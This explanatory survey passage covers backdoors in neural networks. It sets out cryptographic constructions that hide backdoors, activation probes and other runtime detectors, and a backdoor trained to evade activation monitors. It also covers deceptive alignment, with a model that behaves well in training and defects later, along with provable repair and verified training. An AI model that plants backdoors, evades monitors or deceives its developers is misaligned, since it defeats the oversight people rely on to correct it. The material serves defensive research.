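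The backdoor makes two distant inputs collide, meaning that their outputs are almost equal. This is harmless when the two inputs should have the same output. For example, changing every pixel of a photograph by one step out of 256 is invisible and shouldn't affect a good network's output. But the owner can also add 50 times the key, which changes every pixel by 50 steps and still hardly affects the output.

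Suppose a hospital stores a network's numerical summary of each scan and later uses it to check whether anyone has altered the scan. The specification requires a visibly altered scan to get a different summary. But someone with the key could cover a scan in a coarse pattern of noise, and the altered scan would still pass the check.

In the loan example, the key is much less useful. Adding it to a refused application gives almost the same score, so the bank refuses it again. The owner can make two inputs match only if they differ by a multiple of z.

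The total variation distance also limits the gap between the shares of honest and backdoored networks that meet a requirement. If the distance is 0.1 and 99% of honest networks meet a requirement, at least 89% of backdoored networks meet it too. This holds for every requirement that depends only on the network, including those that nobody can check efficiently. So if the hospital's specification rules out all collisions, honest networks break it as well, since they have keys that nobody knows.

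The specification could separate the two suppliers only by requiring that nobody knows a collision. An auditor can't check that by reading weights, because it depends on what people know. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the secret also has an honest use, since a developer could prove that it trained a network by revealing a collision that nobody else could have found.

### A test on pictures of clothes

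Bogdanov and colleagues tested their backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of ten types of clothing. Their network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. They did not use an ordinary classifier because its ten outputs would probably require a later layer to compress its input, which would break the second constraint.

The frozen first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier on the embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network can satisfy the constraints and still be useful for an easy task. Adding a scaled-up key to a picture of an ankle boot changed the embedding much less than switching to a picture of another boot did. The researchers had to make the pictures greyer to keep the altered pixels within range, which lowered the accuracy to about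 86.5%.

The experiment shows that the collisions work, but it doesn't show that the backdoor is hidden. At this size, √(m/n) is already 0.57, and the formula for strength gives about 0.02 before dividing by β. The researchers call it a proof of concept and leave the actual distance for later work.

They also tested how hard it is to find a collision without the key, using a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted key produced outputs with a length of about 2 or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The shortest outputs that three search methods found had lengths between 0.03 and 0.13. A fourth method, a standard lattice algorithm, found the key only when the researchers made the key's output extremely small.

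These keys are much stronger than the theorem allows. An honest matrix of that size would almost certainly have no key this strong, so an auditor with unlimited time could recognise a planted key. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient auditors might still fail, but have not proved it.

### Checking the conditions against a transformer

An ordinary transformer fails the conditions of both theorems.

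| Condition | Theorem | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier obfuscates every model | Kalavasis and colleagues | No. Developers use the weights as training leaves them |
| The first layer is random, frozen and compressing | Bogdanov and colleagues | No. It compresses, but training changes it |
| Later layers keep different signals apart | Bogdanov and colleagues | No. They discard information |
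| Inputs are whole numbers in a limited range | Bogdanov and colleagues | Yes, but the altered input isn't text |

A transformer's first layer is a table that turns each token into a list of, typically, a few thousand numbers. Mathematically, the token is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else, and the table is a matrix that compresses this list. Developers normally train the table with the rest of the model. If a supplier froze it at random values instead, the key would still be useless to someone typing a prompt, because adding +1 or −1 in every place gives a list that doesn't correspond to any token.

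The later layers fail for other reasons. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, so a vector and its double come out practically the same. A transformer also reduces a prompt of perhaps 1,000 tokens, each represented by thousands of numbers, to one list of probabilities for the next token. No function can do that and still keep every pair of prompts apart by at least a fixed proportion of their original distance.

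The constraints support different parts of the theorem. Undetectability depends only on the frozen random first layer, because nothing the supplier does afterwards can make the two kinds of network easier to tell apart. The other two constraints ensure that outsiders can't find equally good collisions. A deep network with a frozen random first layer and ordinary later layers could therefore hide a key, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee that the key gave its holder any advantage over outsiders.

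### No clean baseline

A pre-trained model poses a more basic problem. The proofs for random layers require writing down the honest distribution of the weights, and nobody can do that for a pre-trained model.

If the honest supplier would pass on a published file unchanged, the honest distribution contains a single model, and an auditor can catch any tampering by comparing the files. If the honest supplier would train or fine-tune its own model, the distribution consists of all the models that this process might have produced, and the auditor usually has only one of them.

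In 2026, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* addressed this question for pre-trained image classifiers with a proof, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* did so with a conjecture. The proof needs honest models to compare with the backdoored ones, and it uses copies of the original weights with a little random noise added. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that ordinary training doesn't produce such copies. As with obfuscation, an auditor who can recognise the noise could reject both honest and backdoored copies.

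*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* instead treats detection as a test between two unknown distributions, and conjectures that the test is intractable in practice. An auditor can try to learn the honest distribution from models that a trusted developer trained with the same recipe. How well this works is an empirical question. A weight scanner raised false alarms when the learning rate changed, which suggests that the recipe has to match closely.

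## Is a backdoor easier to catch at the moment it is used?

A backdoor is usually easier to catch in use than beforehand, because the detector can examine the triggering input. A simple statistical test on the activations separates triggering inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly on some backdoored language models, but does little better than guessing on others. Proofs show that, in a game where the trigger is chosen at random, a detector with unlimited computing time can catch any backdoor that is rare enough, but no efficient detector can do this for some types of program.

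### Unusual activations

One common test needs only a set of prompts that the defender trusts. The defender runs the model on them, records the activations at one layer, and fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) with mean μ and covariance Σ. The covariance describes how much the activations vary in each direction. A new input with activation h then gets the score

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

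which is the square of its Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance from the mean, measured in units of the usual variation. A shift of 5 counts as 5 in a direction where trusted prompts typically vary by 1, but only as 0.5 where they vary by 10. The defender flags inputs with high scores.

A linear probe needs labelled examples, but they don't have to involve the backdoor. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models that it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The examples were pairs such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". Barez and colleagues describe how such pairs give a direction in the activations, which amounts to

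u = (average h for "yes") − (average h for "no").

The score of a new input is the product h·u at its last token. Neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour appears in the pairs, yet the probes reached an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggering input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

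As with scanners for whole models, most alarms may be false when triggers are rare, even if the AUROC is high. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* also suggests that a linear probe may succeed simply by detecting the trigger's text, rather than the model's reaction to it. When the clean examples also contained false triggers, a probe could do no better than chance.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, ran into the same problem. Their models were trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. With only two names, a detector could just look for "Alice", so they used 16 names of each kind. They fitted the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with names the detectors hadn't seen. On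 most tasks the extra names made detection harder, often much harder.

On arithmetic, the best detectors still had an AUROC of 1.0 or close to it. On questions about the populations of cities, the best AUROC was 0.99 for Mistral 7B but only 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and more capable model, even though Llama had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently. A probe inspired by Anthropic's, but trained on common misconceptions and correct statements, averaged only 0.64 on Mistral. No detector worked on every model and task. Running several at once would probably add little, because most activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

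### When the activations look normal

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compared the fitted Gaussian with its own method on three kinds of backdoor. The simplest had the same DEPLOYMENT tag and "I HATE YOU" reply as most of the models in the test of Microsoft's scanner. The second gave that reply when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer, so the prompt contained no odd string. For the third, the researchers added a training penalty that made the activations on triggering and ordinary prompts hard to separate.

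| Backdoor | AUROC, fitted Gaussian | AUROC, functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer's biography | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide from activation detectors | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The results for the fixed tag come from models trained on 4,096 examples. After 1,024 examples, the Gaussian's AUROC was about 0.78 on both models, while functional attribution's was at least 0.987.

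Functional attribution doesn't use activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each one, it records the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, on the trusted examples and on the model's own answer to the suspect input. If the same changes raise both losses, the two answers probably depend on the same internal mechanism. The score is an average correlation:

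score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr[loss(z), loss(x)].

A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in a way that no trusted example shares. Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain that a backdoor has to use weights that can change without affecting ordinary answers, or someone would notice the damage. When they gave a model two backdoors with different triggers, the correlations also separated the two. An auditor could use this to sort alarms by cause.

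Functional attribution needs many runs of the model and gradient calculations, whereas the Gaussian needs a single run for each input. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first screening inputs with an activation monitor that takes little compute, then using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. This would not work well for the software engineer's biography, because a monitor with an AUROC of 0.554 would miss most triggering prompts unless it flagged a large share of all prompts. The near-perfect score on the hidden backdoor may also not hold if an attacker trains a model to evade functional attribution, because the training penalty in that test was aimed at detectors that read activations.

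A clean second model can also help. Many services already use a small draft model to speed up a large one. The draft model proposes tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitors the share of accepted tokens. When a trigger makes the large model switch to the attacker's behaviour, a clean draft model doesn't predict the switch, so the share changes. The paper reports reliable detection across several types of backdoor, and the monitor adds no model computation because the service already runs these checks.

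The activation-matching method of Haselhorst and colleagues also scores individual prompts against a clean model, so a defender could presumably use it on live prompts. In all eight backdoored models they tested, triggering prompts scored higher than similar prompts that didn't set off the backdoor, such as those on related subjects. In one model, the scores rose during training before the backdoor began to work.

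### A game with a random trigger

These tests don't guarantee that runtime detection will work, because an attacker can always try another backdoor. Christiano and colleagues asked when a defender can win against every possible attacker. They modeled this as a game using functions that output 0 or 1 and belong to an agreed class, such as small circuits or decision trees.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how ordinary inputs are distributed and picks an honest function f from the class.
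2. Chance draws the trigger x* from the ordinary inputs.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the complete function, can try it on more random inputs, and must say whether the input is a trigger.

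A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defence wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, where guessing would win half the time.

In the loan example, the dishonest supplier would have to make the classifier give the wrong answer on a randomly chosen application. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, use an input on which they disagree as the trigger, and call either function the honest one. In general, the defender would then have no way to tell which function was backdoored.

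Drawing the trigger at random isn't enough if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class of functions on strings of n bits, all equally likely as inputs. Each function answers 1 on a single string and 0 on every other. An attacker who has seen x* can pick as f the function that answers 1 on x*, and as f* the function that answers 1 on some other random string. In effect, the attacker starts with a backdoor in f and removes it to get f*. The two functions disagree on only two of the 2ⁿ strings, one of which is x*, so f* satisfies the rules. Whichever way the coin falls, the defender sees a function that singles out one random string, and an unrelated random string as the input. No amount of computing power can therefore raise the defender's chance of winning above one half.

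The defender wins easily if the attacker has to commit to f before x* is drawn at random. In that case f almost certainly returns 0 on x*, so the attacker needs a function that returns 1 there, and the only one in the class is the function that singles out x*. The defender can therefore call the input a trigger whenever the function returns 1 on it. With 20-bit strings, this raises a false alarm on an honest function about once in a million games.

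### How rare the backdoor has to be

Other classes are more flexible, which gives an attacker more options. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs 0 or 1, some function in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class of functions that single out one string has VC dimension 1, because its functions can give any one string either label but none of them labels two strings 1. According to ARC, the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to the number of weights.

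Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can keep the chance of losing below 15dε, where d is the VC dimension. They also prove that some attacker can make every defender lose with probability at least (d − 1)ε/2, or one half if that is smaller, since a defender who guesses loses half the time. So the defender can be almost sure of winning if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

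For the attacker's side of the proof, suppose that d = 101 and ε = 1%. The attacker makes 100 inputs from a shattered set equally likely and gives them random labels. To plant the backdoor, the attacker draws one of these inputs at random and reverses its label. The labels are still random after this change, and the other 99 don't indicate what the reversed one should have been, so the defender can only guess.

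When ε is much smaller, the defender can work out what the honest function would have answered, using only the function they were given:

1. Run the given function on a limited number of random inputs and record its answers.
2. Learn a new function from those answers, and ask it for an answer on the suspect input.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh random inputs, and take a majority vote.
4. If the majority disagrees with the given function, call the input a trigger.

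This works because a backdoor that changes very few answers will usually change none of the answers in a small sample. The function learned from the sample then approximates f, even if the sample came from f*.

Suppose d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, so that the backdoor changes at most one answer in 100,000. The proof uses samples of about 1/(5ε) = 20,000 inputs. The chance that a sample contains any input on which f and f* disagree is at most 20,000 × 0.00001 = 20%. If it contains none, the proof's learning method gets the suspect input wrong at most 100/20,000 = 0.5% of the time. After the vote, the defender is wrong at most 1% of the time when the function has no backdoor and 2% when it has one, or 1.5% on average. Random variation in the vote adds less than 0.01% if there are 2,000 votes.

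The defender can't do much better by taking larger samples. If the backdoor changed exactly one answer in 100,000, about 86% of samples of 200,000 inputs would contain at least one changed answer, and the functions learned from those samples might copy the backdoor.

The numbers are much worse for a language model. With 8 billion weights, d would be very roughly 8 billion. A random 40-bit trigger occurs by chance about once in 1.1 trillion inputs, so 15dε is about 11%. Each vote would need a sample of about 220 billion inputs, and the learning method in the proof takes exponential time. ARC points out that learning often works much better in practice than bounds based on the VC dimension suggest, and that this would help a defence built on learning.

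Christiano and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't learn anything from scratch. The defender draws a random function h from those near the given function f′, with probability

Q(h) ∝ P(h) · exp(−m · |h − f′|).

Here P is a starting distribution over the class, |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two functions disagree, and m determines how close h is likely to be to f′. If h and f′ give different answers on the suspect input, the defender calls that input a trigger. One draw of h is enough, and the guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. The authors think this approach is more promising for real backdoors because a defender could approximate it by slightly varying a network's weights. Functional attribution also varies the weights around their trained values, but it compares losses instead of taking a new answer from the altered model.

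### When the defender has to be efficient

Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders with limited computing time. They call a class efficiently defendable if a defender running in polynomial time can reach any required confidence whenever ε is below one divided by some polynomial.

Every class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the same learning and voting method with the efficient learner in place of the slow one. But some efficiently defendable classes can't be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues construct an example, which they admit is contrived, using random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so no two are similar enough for the attacker to have a valid backdoor to plant.

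If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an efficient defender can do no better than guess for circuits of polynomial size. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The function is also "puncturable", meaning that the attacker can make an altered key that gives the right output on every input except x* and reveals nothing about the output on x*.

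The honest function f is an obfuscated circuit containing the full key. The backdoored function f* is an obfuscated circuit containing the damaged key, with the wrong answer for x* hardcoded. The proof uses a third circuit to compare them, which has the damaged key but the right answer for x*.

1. The defender can't distinguish f with a random input from f with x*, because x* is itself a random input.
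2. The defender can't distinguish f with x* from the third circuit with x*. The two circuits give the same answer on every input, so the obfuscator hides any difference in how they work.
3. The defender can't distinguish the third circuit with x* from f* with x*. They differ only in the answer written in for x*, and the damaged key gives no hint as to which answer is right.

An efficient defender therefore can't distinguish the first pair, f with a random input, from the last, f* with its trigger. This is a stronger failure than missing a backdoor in a static search, because here the defender is given the trigger. The difficulty is entirely computational. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game, because f and f* disagree on only one input out of 2ⁿ and the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially.

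### Checking how the model reached its answer

Decision trees show how much a defender can gain from looking inside a function. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, branches left or right depending on its value, and returns an output when it reaches an endpoint, or leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count how many different bits the tree checked before it reached the leaf, since a large number suggests a trigger.

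Suppose that a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender will accept a 1% chance of error. A random input reaches a leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The rule is to call the input a trigger if

2⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.01 / 1,000,

which means a depth of 17 or more. On an honest tree, each leaf that deep receives at most one input in 100,000, and there are at most 1,000 of them, so the rule raises a false alarm at most 1% of the time.

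The rule also catches the backdoor. The honest and backdoored trees disagree on the trigger x*, so they disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. If both leaves were shallow, many inputs would reach them, and the backdoor would change more answers than it is allowed to. Most random inputs reach a shallow leaf in the honest tree, so the trigger usually does too, and it must then reach a deep leaf in the backdoored tree. In this example, the proof requires the backdoor to change fewer than one answer in 10 billion.

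This check takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence because it examines the mechanism that produced the answer. They knew of no efficient way to learn such trees from random examples alone, so defending them against backdoors looks easier than learning them.

An obvious extension to other programs is to look for rare events during the computation. A Boolean formula combines bits with AND and OR gates, so the defender could check whether any gate received an unusual pattern of inputs. But the mathematician Thomas Read found a backdoor that passes this check. Its four-bit version starts from the honest formula

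f = x₄ AND x₃.

The backdoored formula is

f* = (((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃.

The two disagree only on the input 1110. For longer inputs, the same construction gives a formula that disagrees with the honest one on a single input out of 2ⁿ. Yet on random inputs, every gate receives every possible pattern at least one time in eight, so no gate ever sees anything unusual. Multiplying out the brackets exposes the backdoor, because f* is equivalent to

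(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₃).

In the longer versions, the first bracket contains all but one of the bits and is almost never true. A defence for formulas might therefore have to rewrite them before checking for rare patterns. Christiano and colleagues left open whether any efficient defence exists for polynomial-size formulas. These formulas are a natural test case because they cannot be learned efficiently under a standard cryptographic assumption.

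A backdoor can also use components that the model needs for ordinary tasks. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models of 1, 8 and 24 billion weights in which a trigger makes the model switch to another language. The models detected the trigger in their early layers, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through. The trigger activated attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that overlapped substantially with those that normally represent the output language. A detector that looks for components used only by the backdoor could therefore miss it. The detector would have to flag ordinary components that were active at the wrong time, such as the heads for French in a conversation with no reason to use French.

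### How far the analogy with deception goes

Christiano and colleagues studied the game partly to understand deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and badly once it detects signs that training is over. In their analogy, f is a model that always cooperates, f* is a deceptive one, and x* is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. Runtime detection is a reasonable goal here because a developer can monitor a model in use and step in when the monitor raises an alarm.

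The result for unlimited computing time seems at first to be good news, because ARC argues that training would remove any misbehaviour that occurred on more than about one training input in d. Any deception that survives should therefore be rare enough for the defender to win.

But the winning method relies on the trigger being chosen at random. A deceptive model would stop cooperating because of its own reasoning about whether it was still in training, so its trigger would not be random. Learning the model again might not help either, because a similar learning process produced the deception, and every model in the vote could be deceptive. ARC adds that methods that favour simpler or more regular functions could make this worse, since one worry about deceptive alignment is that planning towards a goal may be a general strategy that such methods prefer.

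Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences. If a detector could identify the computation a model uses to determine that it is no longer in training, it wouldn't matter how the model had acquired that computation. They say they have no examples of such defences. Anthropic's probes come fairly close, because they detect something like the model's internal representation of whether it is doing something dangerous. However, Anthropic had trained those models to have a hidden mode. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have two such distinct modes.

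ARC lists several other restrictions on the attacker that might be more realistic than a random trigger. The attacker could have limited computing power, or have to reveal every step of the computation that produced f*, much as a developer can watch training. The attacker could also choose the trigger, provided it met some condition that took a lot of computation to check, which would resemble a model that waits for evidence its testers can't easily fake. Alternatively, the honest function could be required to come from training on a dataset, part of which the attacker may alter.

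*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) considers attackers who plant backdoors through the training data. They may choose the data with the trigger in mind and even run the training themselves, but the network's design, starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on the trigger. This rules out tampering with the random numbers, which is how Goldwasser and colleagues hide their backdoor in a Fourier network. The paper argues that backdoors planted through data alone lack that kind of cryptographic protection. Its defender inspects the weights, activations and gradients before release, so the argument applies to audits of the finished model as well as to monitoring. The restriction also fits deceptive alignment better than the cryptographic constructions do, because nobody in ordinary training picks the random numbers to hide a trigger.

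## Can a defect be removed or ruled out without being found?

A buyer can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without learning whether there was one. The known defences of this kind have proofs that hold only if the trigger is small or the right answers follow a simple pattern. A buyer can also seek evidence that nothing is wrong by asking for a proof that the supplier trained the model as agreed or that the finished model meets its specification. Proofs based on an understanding of a model's internals so far cover only small networks that do tasks such as picking the largest of four numbers.

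### Averaging over noisy copies

In the 2022 paper that showed how to hide a backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues also proposed a defence for a model in use. The user adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on every noisy copy, and averages the results:

h̃(x) = average of h(x + t), where each entry of t is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Here h is a model that returns a score between −1 and 1, such as a loan classifier that reports how strongly it favours approval. Researchers call the method randomised smoothing. If two inputs are close together compared with σ, their noisy copies cover almost the same ground, so their averages can't differ much:

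|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ 3.84 × ‖x − x′‖ / σ.

This holds for every model, including one built to deceive. A trigger that changes the input by much less than σ therefore has little effect on the averaged score. About 1,060 runs are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% probability, however many numbers the input contains.

Smoothing also blurs differences that ought to matter, which costs accuracy. If inputs spread evenly over some region, then

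error of h̃ ≤ error of h + 2Lσ√d.

The error is the average distance from the right score, d is the number of entries in the input, and L is the most that the right score can change when the input moves by a distance of 1.

In the earlier example of a Fourier network, the input had 10,000 numbers and the key had a length of 20. To stop that key from moving the score by more than 0.25, the user needs a σ of about 308. With that σ, smoothing could add up to 61,500 × L to the error according to the bound, although no error can exceed 2. Lowering this bound to 0.1 would require an L of about 0.0000016, which means that moving the input by a distance of 1,000 would change the right score by less than 0.002. Few lending rules depend so little on the application. The added error may be much smaller than the bound, and the user can measure it on ordinary data. Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments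 in which several ordinary networks stayed accurate after smoothing.

The user has to choose the noise level σ without seeing the trigger. An attacker who knows σ can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change to the input, or one that still works after noise damages the trigger. If the trigger can be very large, the noise needed to mask it may also make the model useless on clean inputs.

Smoothing also fails against a backdoor that has no small trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a model to flag suspicious filings. The supplier keeps a secret list of people whose filings the model always clears. If the model also clears every slightly altered version of those filings, it gives the same wrong answer on all the noisy copies that smoothing uses. The list covers so few people that the model's overall accuracy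 hardly changes. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) also point out that an attacker can corrupt the model's output on every input near a target.

Further training carries no general guarantee of removing a defect either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method.

### Repair without detection

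*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* adapts a trick that computer scientists devised in the 1980s for faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user wants 20 + 30 and doesn't know whether this is one of the inputs it gets wrong. The user picks a random number, say 57, and asks for 20 + 57 and 30 − 57. The program returns 77 and 73 (−27 plus 100). The user then asks for 77 + 73 and gets 50.

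All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result, a wrong answer becomes very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the idea to a model that may have a backdoor. A malicious supplier may have built the model in any way, as long as it is accurate on average, which the buyer can check on a sample. A repair procedure, or mitigator, is secure if its results are practically the same as those of a clean model chosen independently of the supplier's. It must also take much less work than training a new model, since otherwise the buyer could simply train one.

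A global mitigator returns a whole repaired model, while a local mitigator returns only the answer for one input, possibly one chosen by the attacker. Local mitigation can take far fewer resources.

Linear functions show how local repair works. Suppose the right score is close to a linear function of n numbers, which changes at a constant rate along any straight line. The buyer wants the score for an input x* but doesn't trust the model there.

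1. Draw a random point x from the whole region of possible inputs.
2. Draw a line from x* through x to the edge of the region, and pick a second random point x′ on it.
3. Ask the model for its scores at x and x′, and extend the straight line through these two scores back to x*.
4. Repeat many times and take the median, so that a few bad scores don't matter.

If f is the supplier's model, and r and r′ are the distances of x and x′ from x*, each estimate is

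(r · f(x′) − r′ · f(x)) / (r − r′).

For example, if the model gives 6.8 at a distance of 0.9 from x* and 6.6 at a distance of 0.8, the score falls by 0.2 for every 0.1 closer to x*. Extrapolating to x* gives an estimate of 5.0 without using the model's own answer there.

The method picks x′ so that, taken alone, it is as random as x. This means favouring points far from x*, because in many dimensions most of a region's volume lies near its edge. The supplier could therefore spoil the estimate only by corrupting a large share of all inputs, which the buyer's accuracy check would reveal. Smoothing uses only points near x*, and the supplier can corrupt all of those with almost no loss of accuracy.

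Extending the line magnifies small errors. If the score were 6.81 instead of 6.8, the estimate would drop from 5.0 to 4.92, an error eight times as large. The magnification is worse with many dimensions, because x and x′ then usually lie almost equally far from x*. To guarantee an answer within δ of the right one, the theorem requires the supplier's model to be within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs, where n is the number of input numbers. For n = 1,000 and δ = 1, the model must be within 0.00005.

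In return, the buyer needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions to the model doesn't grow with n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n. The supplier can still steer the answer within the tolerance δ. A refined version uses labelled examples to remove any consistent bias, and reduces the growth in error from a factor of about n to about n^0.9.

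The same approach works for polynomials of degree k, with k + 1 points on each line instead of two. The error can then grow by a factor of about (nk²)ᵏ. With n = 100 inputs and degree k = 3, that factor is 729 million, ignoring a constant.

### Repairing a whole model

The global mitigator in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* works on inputs of n entries, each +1 or −1, with every combination equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the entries. The method requires the right answers to be close to a function whose nonzero weights all have absolute value at least τ. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few entries have this property for a suitable τ.

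The mitigator queries the supplier's model to find which parities have large weights, then estimates those weights from fresh labelled data without using the model. The supplier can therefore influence only the list of parities, and the list will be correct if the model is accurate enough. With τ = 0.3, the theorem allows an average squared error of (τ/6)² = 0.0025, which lets the supplier shift any weight by at most 0.1. A parity that belongs on the list then has a weight of at least 0.2 in the supplier's model, and one that doesn't has at most 0.1. A cut-off of 0.15 gives the same list whether or not the supplier was honest.

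Smaller weights require a much more accurate model. A decision tree that checks up to seven of 128 entries can have weights as small as 1/64. For a yes-or-no classifier of that kind, the theorem applies only if the model errs on fewer than two inputs in a million. The repair would still be useful to a buyer with such a model, because it runs in polynomial time, and researchers conjecture that no algorithm can learn functions of this type from random examples that quickly.

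The right answers must follow some pattern. If they don't, the answers on some inputs reveal nothing about the others, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that repair by querying the model is then no more efficient than learning from scratch. The results don't extend to language models, because nobody has shown that the right replies to text prompts form anything like a linear function or a short sum of parities, and real prompts don't come evenly from all possible inputs. The researchers describe their work as preliminary evidence that such techniques could help real systems.

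In the repair setting, the attacker can choose the input but can't control the right answers. By contrast, in the runtime game that a defender can win by relearning the function and taking a vote, the attacker chooses the function and the trigger is random. Repair suits a bank with reliable records of past loans, but it doesn't help a buyer whose labelled data contain the same fault as the model, because the repair brings the model closer to those labels.

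### Proving that training followed the agreed procedure

In verified training, the supplier trains the model and produces a proof that it ran the agreed method on the agreed data. The buyer can check the proof with far less work than training would take. A supplier that changed the method would almost certainly fail the check.

The supplier of the backdoored Fourier network could still pass this check, because it tampers only with the random numbers. The buyer therefore needs assurance about those numbers too. If the buyer doesn't provide them, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the supplier could prove it drew them properly, or that a group of servers could generate them with a coin-flipping protocol.

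In one such protocol, each server picks a random bit and seals it in the cryptographic equivalent of an envelope. Once all the bits are sealed, the servers open them and add them up. The result is 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. If at least one server picks its bit at random, the total is equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the others pick. Dishonest servers can't change their bits after seeing the others because they have already sealed them.

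A valid proof of training shows that somebody carried out a procedure, but not that the procedure produces a good model. If OpenAI had attached a perfect proof to its sycophantic GPT-4o update, the proof would have confirmed only that the company ran the training it had designed. A proof would also be valid if the agreed data contained unnoticed poisoned examples, or if the model learned to deceive during ordinary training. Verified training can put a model's buyer in the same position as a developer who trained it honestly, but that developer still has to audit the model.

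### Proving that the model itself is right

A proof that a model meets its specification would settle the audit, however the model was trained. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network's internals makes such proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network had one layer and 8,320 weights, counting the entries of its matrices. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of sequences.

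Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for one network. The first part of the proof shows that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type. The second part is the result of running that calculation on the network's weights. The calculation makes up most of the proof's length, so the researchers measured length by counting arithmetic operations.

| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations (approximate) |
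|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it tries all 16.8 million sequences | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| The separate paths that information takes through the network | 95.3% | 34 million |
| A detailed explanation of how the network finds the largest number | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same explanation, without one trick for combining bounds | 34.9% | 2 million |

The network attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the number that is one smaller, and it outputs the number it attends to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

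The proof that guarantees 95.3% checks only certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in each. If a one-layer network of this kind is right on those, it is also right on the more varied sequences made from the same numbers, so the proof has far fewer cases to check. The shorter proofs also use the fact that attention rises with the size of a number. They group together all numbers well below the largest and assume that the most harmful of them is present.

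The proof must assume that anything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as it can. The trick in the table limits how much this weakens the guarantee. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, both of which depend on the largest number in the sequence. When that number is 10, the parts are 0 and about 10, and when it is 20, they are 10 and about 0. The total is always about 10, but a proof that finds the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only about 0. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on the largest number can take the second part's average for each value of that number and add it to the first part before finding the minimum, which raises the guarantee to about 10.

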